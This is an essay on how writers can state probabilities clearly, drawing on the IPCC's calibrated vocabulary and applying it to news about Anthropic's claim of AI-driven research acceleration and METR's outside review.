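In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the team, meant about a 65% chance. His colleagues had all agreed on the wording, but when he asked them what probability they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tries to prevent this with a fixed vocabulary. "Virtually certain" means a probability of at least 99%, "very likely" at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "about as likely as not" 33 to 66%, "unlikely" at most 33%, and "very unlikely" at most 10%. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues gave people sentences from IPCC reports and found that many read "very likely" as well below 90%, even when they had the definitions. Their interpretations were closer to the IPCC's definitions when the sentence included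 the number next to the word.

The IPCC's "likely" is too wide for AI news because it would cover both a 70% guess about an unreleased model and 98% confidence in a computer-checked proof. Writers who want to use the word can add a number, as in "likely (about 70%)".

The IPCC's practice of rating its confidence in a finding separately from the finding's probability is also worth copying. The confidence rating depends on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. Two claims can both have a probability of 60% when one is based on years of public scores and the other on data that a company has redacted. Readers should know that the second estimate could change a lot in a week.

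Writers often leave out numbers because they fear that readers will trust them less if they admit doubt. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, published in 2020, including one on the BBC News website. Trust fell only slightly when an article gave a numerical range around a figure, such as the unemployment rate, but fell more when the article said in words that the figure was uncertain. The experiments used statistics about the present, so the result may not fully apply to forecasts, but it doesn't support leaving out the numbers.

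### Two passages rewritten

Anthropic's statement to investors that it may soon cross its acceleration threshold is easy to misreport. An excited commentator might have written:

> Anthropic has admitted that its AI is now building itself. Independent investigators have confirmed that progress has doubled, which puts superintelligence a year away.

Almost every clause claims more than the evidence does. A better version, as of mid-November, would be:

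Anthropic says it may soon meet its own threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. METR, a nonprofit that spent 11 weeks with the company's data, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the true figure could be 1.3 or 3 times. METR did not run the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic removed most of the strongest evidence, so other outsiders can't check the estimate. I think there is about a 60% chance that the pace has roughly doubled. Predictions of superintelligence within a year depend on the speed-up continuing to compound, and I give that about a 7% chance.

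The 60% is the 63% from the log, rounded. The 7% comes from multiplying 63% by a 70% chance that AI is the main cause and a 15% chance that the acceleration then compounds for a year without hitting an obstacle. The 70% and the 15% are judgements, and a reader who disagrees with either can see which number to change.

A dismissive commentator might have written about the same announcement:

> Weeks before selling shares, Anthropic says its product is almost too powerful. It gave the only outside reviewers free access and then censored their report, so this is just marketing.

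The facts in this passage are mostly right, and its author has drawn too much from them. It could read:

> Anthropic is about to sell shares, so it gains if investors believe its claim that AI may soon speed up its research dramatically. The outside reviewer, METR, takes no payment but uses Anthropic's models for free, and Anthropic removed much of its evidence. But METR kept control of its conclusions and criticised the company for understating the acceleration in August. I think there is about a 45% chance that the pace of research has roughly doubled and that AI is the main reason.

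The two rewritten passages still differ in tone, and their writers may still disagree about Anthropic. But the probabilities in them are compatible, because 45% is 63% times the same 70%, rounded up.

The two commentators may never get a score for these numbers, because much of the evidence about Anthropic's pace is secret. Each should therefore also publish a forecast that public data will settle, such as a 30% chance that the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score among public models rises by more than 20 points during 2027.
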